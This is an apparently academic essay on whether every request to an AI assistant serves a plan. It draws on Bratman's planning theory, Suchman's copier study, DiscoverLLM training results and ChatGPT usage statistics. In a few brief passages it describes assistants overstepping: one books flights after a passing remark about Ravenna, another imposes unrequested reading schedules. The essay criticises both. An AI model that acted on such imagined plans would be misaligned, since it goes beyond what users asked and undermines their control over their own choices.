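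Play may have benefits that the people playing are not aiming for. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024) suggest that the pleasure people take in making up well-structured problems and getting absorbed in them may support thinking in general. Even a frivolous problem gives people something to plan around. This may be true, though the evidence on what play is good for is thin. Kittens that grow up with toys, for example, are no better at hunting than kittens without them. Even if play does improve thinking, the child who went round the spiral five times was not trying to reason better, and someone who wants a shanty about a toaster has not asked for practice in writing verse.

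### Curiosity

The person who looked up at the Moon on the walk home was curious, not playing. People use the word "curious" for two quite different wishes.

One kind of curiosity is the wish to close a particular gap in knowledge. Chu and Schulz describe studies in which a toy appeared to pass through a solid wall, and eleven-month-old babies then banged the toy, as if to check that it was solid. When babies could see that the wall was an archway with a hole in it, they stopped investigating in this way, because the explanation had settled the one thing they were curious about.

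The other wish is for stimulation, which no single fact would satisfy. People feel it when they are bored and pick up whatever magazine is lying around. Some animal behavior looks similar. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) mentions monkeys that look longer at pictures they have not seen before and rats that prefer complicated mazes. The two wishes are not always easy to separate, since a rat in a complicated maze is also learning its way around.

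Either wish could lead someone to ask how far away the Moon is. The walker wants the distance, so "about 384,000 kilometers on average" is a complete answer. A bored passenger on a long bus ride might ask the same question but find the number a bit dull, and would probably enjoy hearing that the Moon is moving away from us by nearly four centimeters a year. Neither has a plan, yet they would like different answers, so knowing that a request is unplanned is not enough to decide how much to say.

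If the assistant fails to answer, the walker could forget the question by the time they got home without being irrational, because none of their other intentions depended on knowing the distance. The pupil could not do the same, because they have to finish a scale model by Monday. The walker may still be annoyed and look the distance up elsewhere, so unsatisfied curiosity can look rather like an unfinished plan.

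### Whether enjoyment is a further end

A defender of the plan model can reply that the walker asks in order to know, and that the person who wants a shanty asks in order to enjoy it. On this view, every request serves a further end, and the assistant only has to identify it.

Anscombe gives one reason to resist this. She held that we can keep asking what someone wants a thing for until they tell us what they see in it, such as that it is beautiful or fun, and then the question has no further use. "It's funny" is an answer of this kind, because it describes what is good about the shanty, not a later result that the shanty helps to bring about. A person can therefore have a reason for a request without having a further end.

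Some requests are not made for enjoyment either. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* distinguishes doing something because you like it from doing it because you feel like it. Someone who likes looking up facts about space has a reason to do so, namely that they will enjoy it. Someone who types the Moon question on an impulse may not expect to enjoy anything. An assistant that assumed every idle question was a search for pleasure would attribute to some users a goal they do not have, which is the mistake it was supposed to avoid.

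Even if we let the defender count pleasure and knowledge as ends, they give the assistant little help in responding. When a user asks a question in order to know the answer, the assistant learns nothing from that plan beyond the question. If the user wants a shanty about a toaster for pleasure, the assistant learns only that the shanty should be fun, which was already fairly clear from the request.

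An assistant can still benefit from knowing exactly what a person enjoys about an activity. Someone stuck on seven down in a crossword may ask about the clue. If they enjoy solving the puzzle, they will want a hint, and the full answer will spoil it for them. The assistant needs to know this and can't tell from the clue alone. But it is a fact about how the person wants to do the crossword, and the assistant can act on it without supposing that the crossword serves any further purpose.

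## The case that purposes take shape in the exchange

Someone who asks an assistant about Byzantium may want only an interesting answer. Half an hour later, the same person may want a list of books about mosaics, or a trip to Ravenna to see some. Some critics of the plan model consider cases like this the important ones. They think that users often have purposes, but form or change them by acting. If so, an assistant that tries to recognize the plan behind the first message is looking for something that does not exist yet.

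This view is older than language models. Its founding case is a study of people trying to use a photocopier.

### A copier with a plan for its users

Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) grew out of her work as an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Reports had reached the center that customers found one of the company's copiers too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices, and saw that they were confused and that she was too. She then studied people using the same machine with an "expert help system", a computer program that showed them on a screen what to do next. (The study came out as a book in 1987, and an expanded edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, followed in 2006.)

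A copier suits the plan model about as well as any setting could. Its users can want only what a copier does, and most of the steps have to come in a fixed order. The program began by asking about the original and the copies, for example whether the original was bound. It turned the answers into a job specification with a plan attached, and showed the user that plan as a series of instructions. The designers reasoned that the instructions described the plan and the user was following the instructions, so the user must be following the plan. From then on, the program treated every user action it could detect as a step in that plan.

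The program chose each instruction by working backwards from the end of the plan. If the copying was not finished, it checked whether everything was ready for printing, and if a cover was still open, it showed the instruction for closing it. It therefore needed no memory of what had happened. When two users repeated a job at a smaller size, with their journal still under the closed cover, the program went straight to the instruction to press the start button, as one of them had predicted.

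Suchman filmed first-time users of the machine. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because partners have to tell each other what they think is going on. Her transcripts have four columns. The first holds the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, and the second holds the few actions that it could. The other two give the machine's response and the designers' reason for it.

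### What the copier could not detect

The same two users wanted two-sided copies of pages from the journal. The part of the machine that made two-sided copies accepted only loose sheets, so they first had to make a loose master copy by copying the journal page by page under a lid called the Bound Document Aid. They then made their two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they tried again.

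They did not change the job specification, because they still wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The program showed them how to open the Bound Document Aid, the first step in making the master they already had. One of them expected the machine to carry on once it realized that they had "done all that", but nothing happened for eight seconds. They looked at the job specification, left it as it was, and got the same instruction again. One of them then opened and shut the lid, hoping that the machine would "think we're done". The screen moved on one instruction and then went back. At last they saw that the instructions were still for copying a bound document, so they returned to the question about whether the original was bound. One of them suggested answering no, and the other agreed, saying "Not anymore."

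The program could detect covers opening and closing, documents going into the trays, and choices on the screen. It could not detect what was on a page, so it could not tell that the order was wrong. It did not record that the pair had already made a master copy, and it could not hear them say so. Nor could it tell whether there was a document on the glass. According to Suchman, the trick with the lid would have worked if they had opened and closed the smaller cover inside it instead.

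Suchman's explanation is that any stated intention belongs to some larger purpose and has smaller ones inside it. The pair's answer was still true of the job as a whole, but by following the plan they had made it false of the next step.

A modern assistant would probably have avoided this mistake, because it could have read the users' remarks and learned about the master copy. The pair also had a purpose throughout, because Suchman gave the participants their tasks. The episode is good evidence that a description of someone's plan can go out of date while they carry it out, but much weaker evidence about people who arrive without an end in mind.

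### Plans as something people use

Suchman accepts that people make plans but denies that plans determine what people do. She begins with a contrast between two navigators, which she takes from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman. The European plots a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards his destination and steers by the wind, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat. He can point to the destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman thinks that all action is like the Trukese navigator's, even when the person has a plan.

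She also uses the example of a shopping list, which the philosopher John Searle took from Anscombe. The list tells the shopper what to buy, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between two brands of butter. The shopper still uses it to decide what to look for next, to know when the shopping is finished, and perhaps to explain the purchases afterwards. On Suchman's account, plans in general work like this. They are vague in advance because nobody can foresee all the circumstances. Afterwards, people describe what they did as if the plan had covered it, and leave out what they improvised.

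Much of this fits Bratman's example of a plan to fly home that left open how he would get to the airport. Like him, the navigator knows where he is going. But Suchman goes further in a remark about conversation. When a listener misunderstands us, we rephrase, and sometimes we are doing more than finding better words for what we already meant. What we intend depends on how the other person responds, so the response makes our own intentions clearer to us. If that is right, the exchange shapes people's ends as well as their means. She makes the remark in passing, though, and a study that gave people set tasks could hardly test it.

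### Goals without plans

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, reached a similar view by trying to build machines that act. Working in MIT's AI laboratory, they objected to the idea that a plan is like a computer program, carried out step by step. Suppose you are about to walk through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. The door may be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen. A planner can anticipate the closed door, but nobody can list every possible lucky find. Whoever carries out the plan therefore needs about as much sense as whoever made it.

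Agre and Chapman suggest that using a plan is like following another person's instructions, which you have to interpret and fit to the situation. The plan is one resource among others, and you keep deciding afresh what to do. This conflicts with Bratman, who thinks plans are useful partly because people do not keep reconsidering them.

They also claim that something can pursue goals sensibly without a plan, and they wrote a program called Pengi to illustrate this. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. A block slides in a straight line, so it has to be lined up with the bee. In one situation no block is lined up, but the penguin can kick one to the right so that it stops against another block, in line with the bee, and then kick it again. A conventional planner might work out all four moves in advance and then keep checking that they still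 made sense. Pengi works out its next move afresh at every moment, although it can take account of what may happen later.

Pengi shows that something can pursue a purpose step by step without a plan, but not that purposes form along the way, because its goal never changes. The person who wanted a dumpling recipe had only a vague wish to cook more, but somebody making dinner from whatever is in the fridge might ask what goes with leeks, and then whether yogurt can replace cream, deciding everything as it comes up.

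### Choosing ends and means together

On Bratman's account, people first settle on an end and then think about how to achieve it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous 2026 conference abstract, argues that they do both at once. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, compares the results with what it expected, and adjusts its expectations. In the "model-based" kind, the learner also learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation, so it can simulate a series of actions before choosing one. The abstract proposes that planning is this kind of simulation. Since the learner works out what an outcome is worth by simulating the steps that lead there, it selects the end and the means together.

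An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose someone would value a Saturday in the hills at 10, a Saturday at a museum at 7, and a Saturday stuck at home at 0. The bus to the hills turns up half the time, and the tram to the museum turns up nine times out of ten. The hills are then worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the museum is worth 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so the person chooses the museum. If the bus turned up eight times out of ten, the hills would be worth 8 and the person would choose them instead. The more reliable bus would change which goal the person chose, even though they liked the hills no more than before.

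In support, the abstract cites experiments in which people make two choices in a row, and the first affects which options they are likely to get in the second. Their first choices reflect both the odds and the value of the later options. This shows that people consider means when they choose ends, but Bratman could agree. He could say that the person compares the two outings, settles on the museum, and only then looks up the tram times.

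Still, the argument is a useful warning about requests. Someone who asks when the Saturday bus to the hills leaves sounds just like the traveller at the station, who means to catch his train. But the person asking about the bus may be doing so because they have not yet decided whether to go.

### Training a model to help people find out what they want

Some researchers have begun to build this idea into assistants. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, but the user cannot say why and asks for a unique tone. The assistant asks what kind, which does not help because the user does not know yet. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. After several more turns, the user realizes that they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still reveals something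 personal.

Kim and colleagues wanted to train language models to handle such users. Nobody can observe what a real user half wants, so they built simulated users. They started from finished stories, news articles and drawings, and had a language model list the requirements each work met, make them steadily vaguer, and arrange them in a tree. For a poem, a tree might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "a cat".

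A simulated user starts out knowing only a few of the vaguest requirements and can ask only for what it has discovered so far. It discovers a more specific requirement when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that meets it. For example, a user who knows only that the poem should have an animal in it may learn from a draft about a dog that it wants a pet. It can also discover a requirement after several near misses. But the open question "What type of pet?" doesn't help, because the user does not know yet.

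During training, a response earned one point for each requirement that the user newly discovered and lost up to one point for being too long. The researchers trained versions of two small models, Llama and Qwen, and compared them with the original models, both with and without written instructions to help users discover what they want. They also compared them with CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. Each conversation lasted five turns. The table shows the share of requirements that the simulated users discovered, excluding those discovered with every model or with none.

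| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 38.2% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama, with instructions | 37.7% | 43.6% | 40.0% |
| CollabLLM | 37.3% | 45.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama, after DiscoverLLM training | 42.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen, original | 35.2% | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, with instructions | 39.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen, after DiscoverLLM training | 45.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

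The training helped in most cases, but Llama did not improve in technical writing. Kim and colleagues suggest that articles share conventions that a writer must get right first, and that the trained model varied them too much. They also found that Llama did worse with instructions because it mostly asked questions the users could not answer. That result depends heavily on the simulation, because the simulated users were designed to be unable to answer open questions about anything they had not discovered.

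This makes the test with real people more important. Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, against 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If the three groups were about equal in size, only one more person gave a rating that high to the trained model than to the original. Some participants felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming. One complained that the model had removed an idea when asked only to adjust it.

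### Whether the wish was there already

Saying that someone "discovers" what they want suggests that they wanted it beforehand. This is literally true in the simulation. Each tree comes from an existing work, so the simulated user gradually finds out that it wants a particular poem that somebody has already written.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. Their method assumes instead that users have latent wishes, and that the assistant can only bring out what a user is already disposed to want. Suppose the assistant answers the request for an animal poem with a very good poem about a horse. If the tree leads to a cat, the horse is at best a near miss, but a real person might read the poem and decide that they want a horse.

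Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, offer a vocabulary for separating these possibilities. They reviewed 198 papers about interactive systems, mostly tools for writing, designing or coding, and classified what each system's design assumes about details that the user leaves open. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- **Underconstrained.** Any reasonable choice will do. Someone who tells a program to add a sound to an audio scene may not mind how loud it is.
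- **Underexpressed.** The user has a definite answer in mind but has not managed to state it. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and be unable to give the criteria.
- **Indeterminate.** The user has no answer yet but is not indifferent. A designer may arrange sketches on a canvas to find out what they are after, accepting some possibilities and rejecting others.

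The same follow-up question from an assistant would help the parent state a preference, help the designer form one, and probably just annoy the person who does not care about the volume.

Ram and colleagues take a stronger view than Kim and colleagues of what happens when a user picks from options a system offers. They hold that the options partly constitute what the user comes to want, so different options would have produced a different wish. The two views lead to different predictions. If wishes are latent, two competent assistants should lead the same person to roughly the same essay, but if the options help create the wish, the two essays could be very different, and the person might be happy with either.

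Neither work tests this. Kim and colleagues found that only 4 of their 75 participants' conversations contained a real reversal of preference, but people could stick to a wish the assistant had given them. Ram and colleagues classified the assumptions behind designs and did not study users' minds. They cite research on "induced" intents, where people come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. If that happens often, asking users whether they got what they wanted will not settle the question.

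Both views could be partly right, because a taste is different from an intention. The person who asked for the essay may have preferred restrained writing for years, and it makes sense to say that they discovered this taste. But they had not settled on a restrained essay before they saw the drafts, so in Bratman's sense they had no intention to write one. An assistant could have learned about the taste from their earlier messages, but there was no plan to write in that style for it to recognize.

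### Back to Byzantium

The same reasoning applies to the person who wants to hear about Byzantium. Suppose the assistant starts with the emperors who ordered the destruction of religious images. The person asks why an emperor would care about pictures, and the conversation turns to whether an image of Christ can be holy. By the end they are absorbed in an argument they had never heard of when they made the request. Their idea of what makes such a conversation worthwhile may also have shifted from hearing good stories to following the argument.

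The person followed each answer to the next question, from emperors to theology, and found out in the process what they were interested in. A defender of the plan model could reply that the assistant only needs to keep updating its guess about the plan. That would have helped with the copier, where the users had a definite job to do and the program's description of it was out of date. In this conversation, the assistant would only be replacing one imagined plan with another, because the person had no plan about either subject.

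The person's interest also depended on how the assistant opened. If it had begun with mosaics, the person might now be reading about colored glass. The interest in holy images is still genuine, since people get many of their interests from whoever happened to talk to them first. But the assistant could not have found that interest by examining the request more carefully.

A wish that forms in this way may also be tentative. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems they reviewed distinguish what a user would like from what the user has decided on. Most act on whatever the user tells them. If a user remarks that they would love to see the mosaics in Ravenna some day, an assistant built that way could start looking for flights.

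## The reply that planning theory never covered every act

The doodlers, the children on the spiral and the person drifting through Byzantine history all count against the idea that every request is a step in a plan, but they count less clearly against Bratman's theory. A planning theorist can reply that Bratman never said everything people do belongs to a plan, so an example of an unplanned act does not refute him.

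Bratman says that normal adult human beings are planning agents, but he allows that something can act for a purpose without being one. His examples are cats and mice, whose desires and beliefs may be all we need to explain what they do. Even people who can plan do not plan all the time.

Millgram (2013) observes in *Segmented Agency*, a critique of Bratman's later work on self-government, that this work is also modest in scope. Philosophers of agency usually try to say what every agent must be like, but Bratman describes one kind of mind that can govern itself and leaves open whether there are others.

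### A ball caught without thinking

Bratman himself gives an example that is hard for his planning theory. Someone unexpectedly throws him a ball, and he reaches up and catches it. He controls the catch, unlike a blink when something flies at his face. But the catch is quick and unreflective, and he understands intentions largely through their role in planning, so it seems strained to say that it came from an intention.

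In 1984 Bratman called the catch intentional, though he thought he might have caught the ball without intending to do anything. He wondered whether a general intention to protect himself from flying objects could account for it, and left the matter for another occasion. By 1994 he was inclined to say that such acts are voluntary and goal-directed but neither intentional nor unintentional. That view would let him keep the principle that intentional action always rests on some intention. But he wrote, "I am unsure exactly what to say about such cases," and added that he had been unsure in his 1987 book as well.

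The catch is still something he does on either description. Bratman points out that if he had punched somebody in the nose just as spontaneously, the law could punish him for it.

Other philosophers are more willing to attribute intentions to spontaneous acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can wave an arm intentionally without planning to, which calls for a distinction that many credit to John Searle, between intending to do something later and intending to be doing it now. Bratman agrees that a person can have an intention about the present without an earlier one about the future. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the catch involves an intention, but neither needs to assume that it was planned in advance.

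Typing a question, however, is not much like catching a ball, because it takes several seconds and the person chooses the words and could stop halfway. The walker who asks how far away the Moon is presumably intends to find out, so the planning theorist cannot simply class the question with the catch. The better defense is that Bratman says only that intentions are "typically" elements of larger plans, so the walker's intention can be an exception.

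*Acting with AI*, the legal paper, omits that qualification when it says that for Bratman, behavior counts as intentional action because of its relationship to the agent's plans. The omission does little harm in a paper about agents that carry out long tasks, but a designer who took the statement as a rule would conclude that any request typed on purpose has a plan behind it.

### Two targets

Bratman also denies that people intend everything they do intentionally, and his argument applies directly to assistants. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each he guides a missile towards a target, and he gets a reward for hitting either. He knows that the games are linked, so that if he is about to hit both targets at once, both games shut down. Each target is hard to hit, so he sensibly tries for both, and he hits the first through skill.

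He seems to have hit the first target intentionally, since he was aiming at it and hit it through skill. If that required an intention to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he was trying just as hard for that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not carry out together, which Bratman counts as irrational. But trying for both was not irrational. Bratman concludes that he intended something weaker, such as to try for each.

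A user might ask an assistant for help applying for two jobs that start on the same day in different cities. The user plans to try for both and has no plan yet to take either, so they have made no mistake. An assistant that read each application as part of a plan to take that job would find a contradiction, and might ask the user to choose. The user does have a plan, but it is weaker than the two requests suggest.

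The same paper separates what people intend from what they merely expect. Bratman intends to run a marathon and knows that this will wear down his sneakers. He doesn't intend to wear them down, because he isn't disposed to look for ways of doing so. Likewise, the walker may realize that knowing the distance to the Moon would help at a pub quiz. Unless they are also inclined to look for other ways of doing well at quizzes, the quiz is not part of what they intend.

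### Policies and free afternoons

A planning theorist can concede that some acts belong to no plan and still try to show that there are fewer of them than it seems, because plans need not be lists of steps. They include policies, which Millgram describes as open-ended plans to do a certain thing in cases of a certain kind. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) gives the example of a person who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards, and so adopts a rule of having only one glass.

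Some requests that look idle follow from policies. Suppose someone has made it a rule to look up every unfamiliar word they meet while reading, and asks an assistant what a tessera is. The question belongs to a plan, though nobody could have listed it beforehand. If the assistant fails to answer, the reader has to try a dictionary or make an exception to the rule.

Someone who keeps Sunday afternoons free might spend part of one asking an AI assistant about the Moon, then about tides, then about whether fish sleep. The planning theorist can say that these questions fit the person's plans, because the person decided to leave the afternoon open for things like idle questions.

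This is true, but the policy only leaves time for the questions and does not require any of them. If the assistant cannot say whether fish sleep, the person still has a free afternoon and no gap in their plans to fill. By the rough test for planned requests, then, the question about the word is part of the reader's plan, while the question about fish only takes up time that the other person's plans leave free.

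### Exploring on purpose

Exploration can be planned much more fully than this. Suppose someone decides in November to learn about Byzantium over the winter. They set aside Tuesday and Thursday evenings, agree with a friend to visit an exhibition in March, and put off choosing topics until they know more. Like Bratman's trip home, the plan is partial, and they will fill it in by stages.

Suppose someone plans to spend Tuesdays learning about Byzantium before an exhibition in March, and on the first Tuesday types "Talk to me about Byzantium." The request is both exploratory and planned, and both of Bratman's demands apply to it. The person cannot also join a choir that rehearses on Tuesdays, and if the first conversation goes nowhere, they have to find another way into the subject. An assistant that knew about the plan could start with a broad survey, remember in January what it had covered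 in December, and cover what the exhibition will show.

Even here the plan does not contain everything the assistant might want to infer from it. The person may have no reason to start with emperors rather than mosaics. Millgram makes a similar point about plans with the drive up to San Francisco, where two highways would do equally well and the driver's values do not settle which to take, so the driver just has to pick one. If the person's choice is like this, then until they make it there is no choice for the assistant to discover, however well it knows the plan.

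The planned winter also doesn't show that the other person, who typed the same words on a whim, had a plan. The theorist has shown that some explorers are planners, but to rescue the plan model they would have to show that all of them are.

### Loose plans and strict plans

A planning theorist could try to cover these cases by relaxing the idea of a plan. Perhaps the person who asked on a whim had a plan to find something interesting, and the walker had a policy of looking things up when curious. Bratman considered a similar move in his 1984 paper, where he wondered about an intention to avoid flying objects, but he did not rely on it.

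Elijah Millgram, who also wrote the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes an everyday version of the difficulty. Mobile phones have accustomed people to changing their arrangements almost by the minute, and he says that in Bratman's sense these are "scarcely plans at all". He acknowledges that such people say they are only filling in a loose plan, but remarks that it does not look that way to the person waiting for them at lunch. Almost any behavior fits a plan described loosely enough, but the person waiting can no longer rely on that plan.

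An assistant is in much the same position as the lunch date. Here are the four example requests, each with a loose plan that covers it and what one would find instead under a strict account.

| Request | Loose plan | What the assistant learns from the loose plan | Strict plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance to the Moon | Look things up when curious | Nothing beyond the question | None for the walker; for the pupil, the scale model due on Monday |
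| A sea shanty about a toaster | Have some fun this evening | That the song should be fun, which was already clear | None for the song; for a later verse, the song itself |
| Talk about Byzantium | Find something interesting | That a dull answer would be a bad one | None on a whim; for the planner, a winter's reading |
| A Friday train to the interview | Get to another city | That the user wants to travel | Leave after ten and arrive in time to cross the city by two |

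On the loose reading, as on Perrault and Allen's definition, all four requests belong to plans, but knowing this hardly helps the assistant. The train request is the clearest example, because if we describe the user's plan only as "get to another city," the assistant has no reason to prefer one Friday train to another.

If "plan" is read strictly, the assistant learns a good deal about the train and the pupil's scale model. But then not every request belongs to a plan, since the walker, the person who wanted the shanty and the person who asked about Byzantium on a whim had none. The plan model seems both universal and useful only if the meaning of "plan" changes partway through the argument.

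A defender could propose plans of intermediate looseness. Somebody who would like to cook more, for example, has a little more in mind than somebody who would like a nice evening. But the model also has to cover the walker, and only a very loose plan will do that. The defender could instead use strict plans where there is evidence for them and very loose ones everywhere else. This seems sensible, but it concedes the objection, because calling the walker's curiosity a loose plan would then make no difference to what the assistant did.

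### What a loose plan can still rule out

The dilemma is a little too simple, though, because a plan can be vague about what to do and still set firm limits. In the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to spend the next couple of hours studying for an exam. She therefore doesn't need to think about films, the gym or an impromptu shift at the restaurant where she used to work. Her plan may not specify which chapter to read first.

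Suppose that Timna, an hour into studying, wonders how far away the Moon is and asks an assistant. Although her plan to study doesn't explain why she asks, it affects what the assistant should say. If the assistant knows that she is studying, it has a good reason to give her the distance and leave out that the Moon moves about four centimeters farther away each year.

Killing time can also have limits. In another of Millgram's examples, people have to wait until a demonstration is over and public transit is running again. A pizza place would do, unless the pizza is really bad, the music is annoying, or they would have to talk to the other customers, and he says that one can always think of further exceptions. If one of these people asks an assistant for something interesting to read, almost anything will do for now, but they would certainly want to know when the trains are back. An assistant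 that offered to tell them would be helping because it knew of their plan to take one.

This is the best counter to the dilemma, and it shows that users' plans can matter even to requests that are not steps in them. The limit on Timna's answer comes from her plan to study, which her question about the Moon interrupts. In the other case, the plan is to get home, and the article helps nobody get there, though like any pastime it helps pass the time. Knowing these plans helps the assistant decide how long to go on and when to interrupt. But it does not give the question a further purpose, so it does not justify advice about telescopes.

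A user's limits also need some care, because the user can change them. In Bratman's example, a diner with a rule against a second glass of wine is offered one and wants it just this once. Similarly, a user with a rule of putting the phone away at eleven might ask for another shanty at ten past. Bratman thinks that people have some reason to stick to a policy, but that a clear present preference for something else normally outweighs it. He calls sticking to the policy regardless "policy worship." But it can be rational for the diner to keep to the rule if they know that they would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. So an assistant that knew only the user's rule would not know whether they had good reason to follow it tonight. That also depends on how they would feel in the morning, which they can usually judge better than the assistant.

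### Where there is no plan to complete

If a request belongs to no plan, Bratman's standards for plans do not apply to it. A helper who suggests a cab to the airport fills a gap in a traveler's plan to fly home. The walker who has not chosen a telescope has no such gap, because they never intended to do anything that would require one.

An assistant that "completes" the walker's plan is therefore adding a plan. If the walker likes the suggestion and takes up astronomy, the plan becomes theirs only then, so it does not show that the assistant read the question correctly.

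Adding even a good plan can have drawbacks for the user, because people tend to stick to their plans. If the person who asked about Byzantium on a whim accepts a twelve-week reading schedule, they may turn down other things to make time for it, or feel they have fallen behind in something they began for fun.

One could defend an assistant that gives people plans they did not ask for by saying that people are better off with more plans, but this is a poor defense if planning is valuable because it lets people govern their own lives. Bratman thinks that planning is central to how people do this, and that they care about doing it. In his review, Millgram doubts that they care very much. He points to the many romance novels and thrillers about people swept away by passion or events, and to the many people who have children or take jobs under arbitrary bosses, which makes their lives harder to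 plan. The novels are weak evidence, since readers may enjoy in a story what they would hate in life. But Millgram reports that Bratman himself acknowledges, in a footnote, that people sometimes want to lose control.

The objection leaves Bratman's theory mostly intact, because the theory never included the claim that every intention belongs to a larger plan. The plan model needs that claim if it is to account for every request, but Bratman was unwilling to make it even about catching a ball.

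## How much use of AI assistants is unplanned

Doodlers and children at play show that people can act without a plan. The objection is that many requests to AI assistants are also unplanned, which is almost certainly true in absolute terms. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If only one in a hundred was an unplanned request, that would still be 26 million a day. But the plan model would then be a very good rule of thumb, so the objection depends on the share of requests that are unplanned, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

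### How OpenAI sorted the messages

Most of Chatterji's team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The sample covers free and paid individual accounts. It excludes business accounts, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

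Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message, looking at the ten messages before it as well, because a message like "10 more" means nothing alone. The model chose between three categories:

- **Asking.** The user wants information or advice that will help them be better informed or make better decisions. One of the examples in the model's instructions is a question about who was president after Lincoln.
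- **Doing.** The user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, such as making an email more formal.
- **Expressing.** The user wants neither information nor a task.

Over the whole period, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing. In July 2024, Asking and Doing were about equal, and Expressing was just under 8%. About a year later, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Expressing to 13.8%, while Doing had fallen to 34.6%.

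### Why none of the three is the unplanned share

The 11% of messages that ask for nothing don't count as unplanned requests, because they aren't requests. They can also be part of a plan, as when someone types "thanks, that's the one" after the assistant finds the right train to a job interview.

Unplanned requests are spread over the other two categories, along with planned ones. Here is where some of the earlier examples would probably go:

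| Message | Category | Part of a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| How far away is the Moon? (the walker) | Asking | No |
| How far away is the Moon? (the pupil with a scale model due) | Asking | Yes |
| Write a sea shanty about a toaster | Doing | No |
| Add a verse about the crumb tray | Doing | Yes, the song |
| Find a Friday train to the interview | Asking | Yes |

The split would come out at 49, 40 and 11 whether almost none of the requests were unplanned or almost all of them were.

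Chatterji and colleagues' description of Asking also assumes part of what is in dispute. Their introduction says that a user who is Asking wants information "to inform a decision", and they argue that ChatGPT's economic value comes largely from supporting decisions. But their instructions to the model also counted a message as Asking if it would help the user "be better informed". The walker's question therefore counts because the walker is curious, and the paper then describes the walker as someone with a decision to make. That is a reasonable description of questions people ask at work, but by June 2025 about 73% of messages had nothing to do with work. OpenAI now defines Asking on its data page only as seeking information or clarification, though its global report on the same data still mentions better decisions.

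The researchers acknowledge that they never observe users' intentions directly. They treat the model's labels as the best guesses a human reader would make, and the labels agree closely with those of human readers. This agreement supports the labels but doesn't show whether a request belonged to a plan, because a human reader who saw only the question about the Moon also could not tell whether the walker or the pupil had asked it.

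Use outside work can also be planned. Someone organizing a wedding sends dozens of messages that have nothing to do with their job but belong to many plans that must be kept consistent. The rise in the non-work share from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later therefore doesn't show that unplanned use is the norm.

The topics of the messages don't show how much use was unplanned either. Games and role-play made up only 0.4% of messages, but other categories can include idle use too. The researchers counted fiction under Writing, and they put a stray question about Lincoln under Seeking Information, together with product searches. Seeking Information was 24% of messages by mid-2025, and nobody knows how much of it was curiosity.

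### The same labels on other conversations

Other researchers have since applied these categories to different collections of conversations, and the results vary a lot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compares 37,845 conversations from WildChat with newer worldwide figures from OpenAI. WildChat is a public collection whose makers offered free access to a chatbot in return for the transcripts.

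| Conversations | Asking | Doing | Expressing | Work-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 (Chatterji and colleagues) | 49% | 40% | 11% | 27% (June 2025) |
| ChatGPT, newer OpenAI figures (Ma and colleagues) | 42.1% | 39.8% | 18.1% | 37.3% |
| WildChat, Australia (Ma and colleagues) | 13.9% | 74.8% | 11.3% | 61.1% |

The comparison does not show that Australians are unusually businesslike, because people chose to use WildChat, and Ma and colleagues counted academic and other productivity-related requests as work, along with paid jobs. They did not check the labels by hand, and they warn against treating the comparison as controlled. A high share of Doing also does not mean a high share of plans, since about 8.5% of the Australian conversations were requests for fiction.

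In the Australian collection, self-expression topics, which include chitchat, personal reflection and role-play, were mostly below 10% of conversations until late 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. The researchers suggest that users found new uses for chatbots as they got used to them, but a change in who was using the free service could also explain the rise. Either way, an estimate of idle use from one year of this collection would have been badly wrong for the next.

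### Personal use

The best evidence on non-work use comes from chat histories that users shared themselves. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Most conversations in every country were personal, from 55.0% in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. The participants did paid piecework online, and many were students, so they are not representative of their countries.

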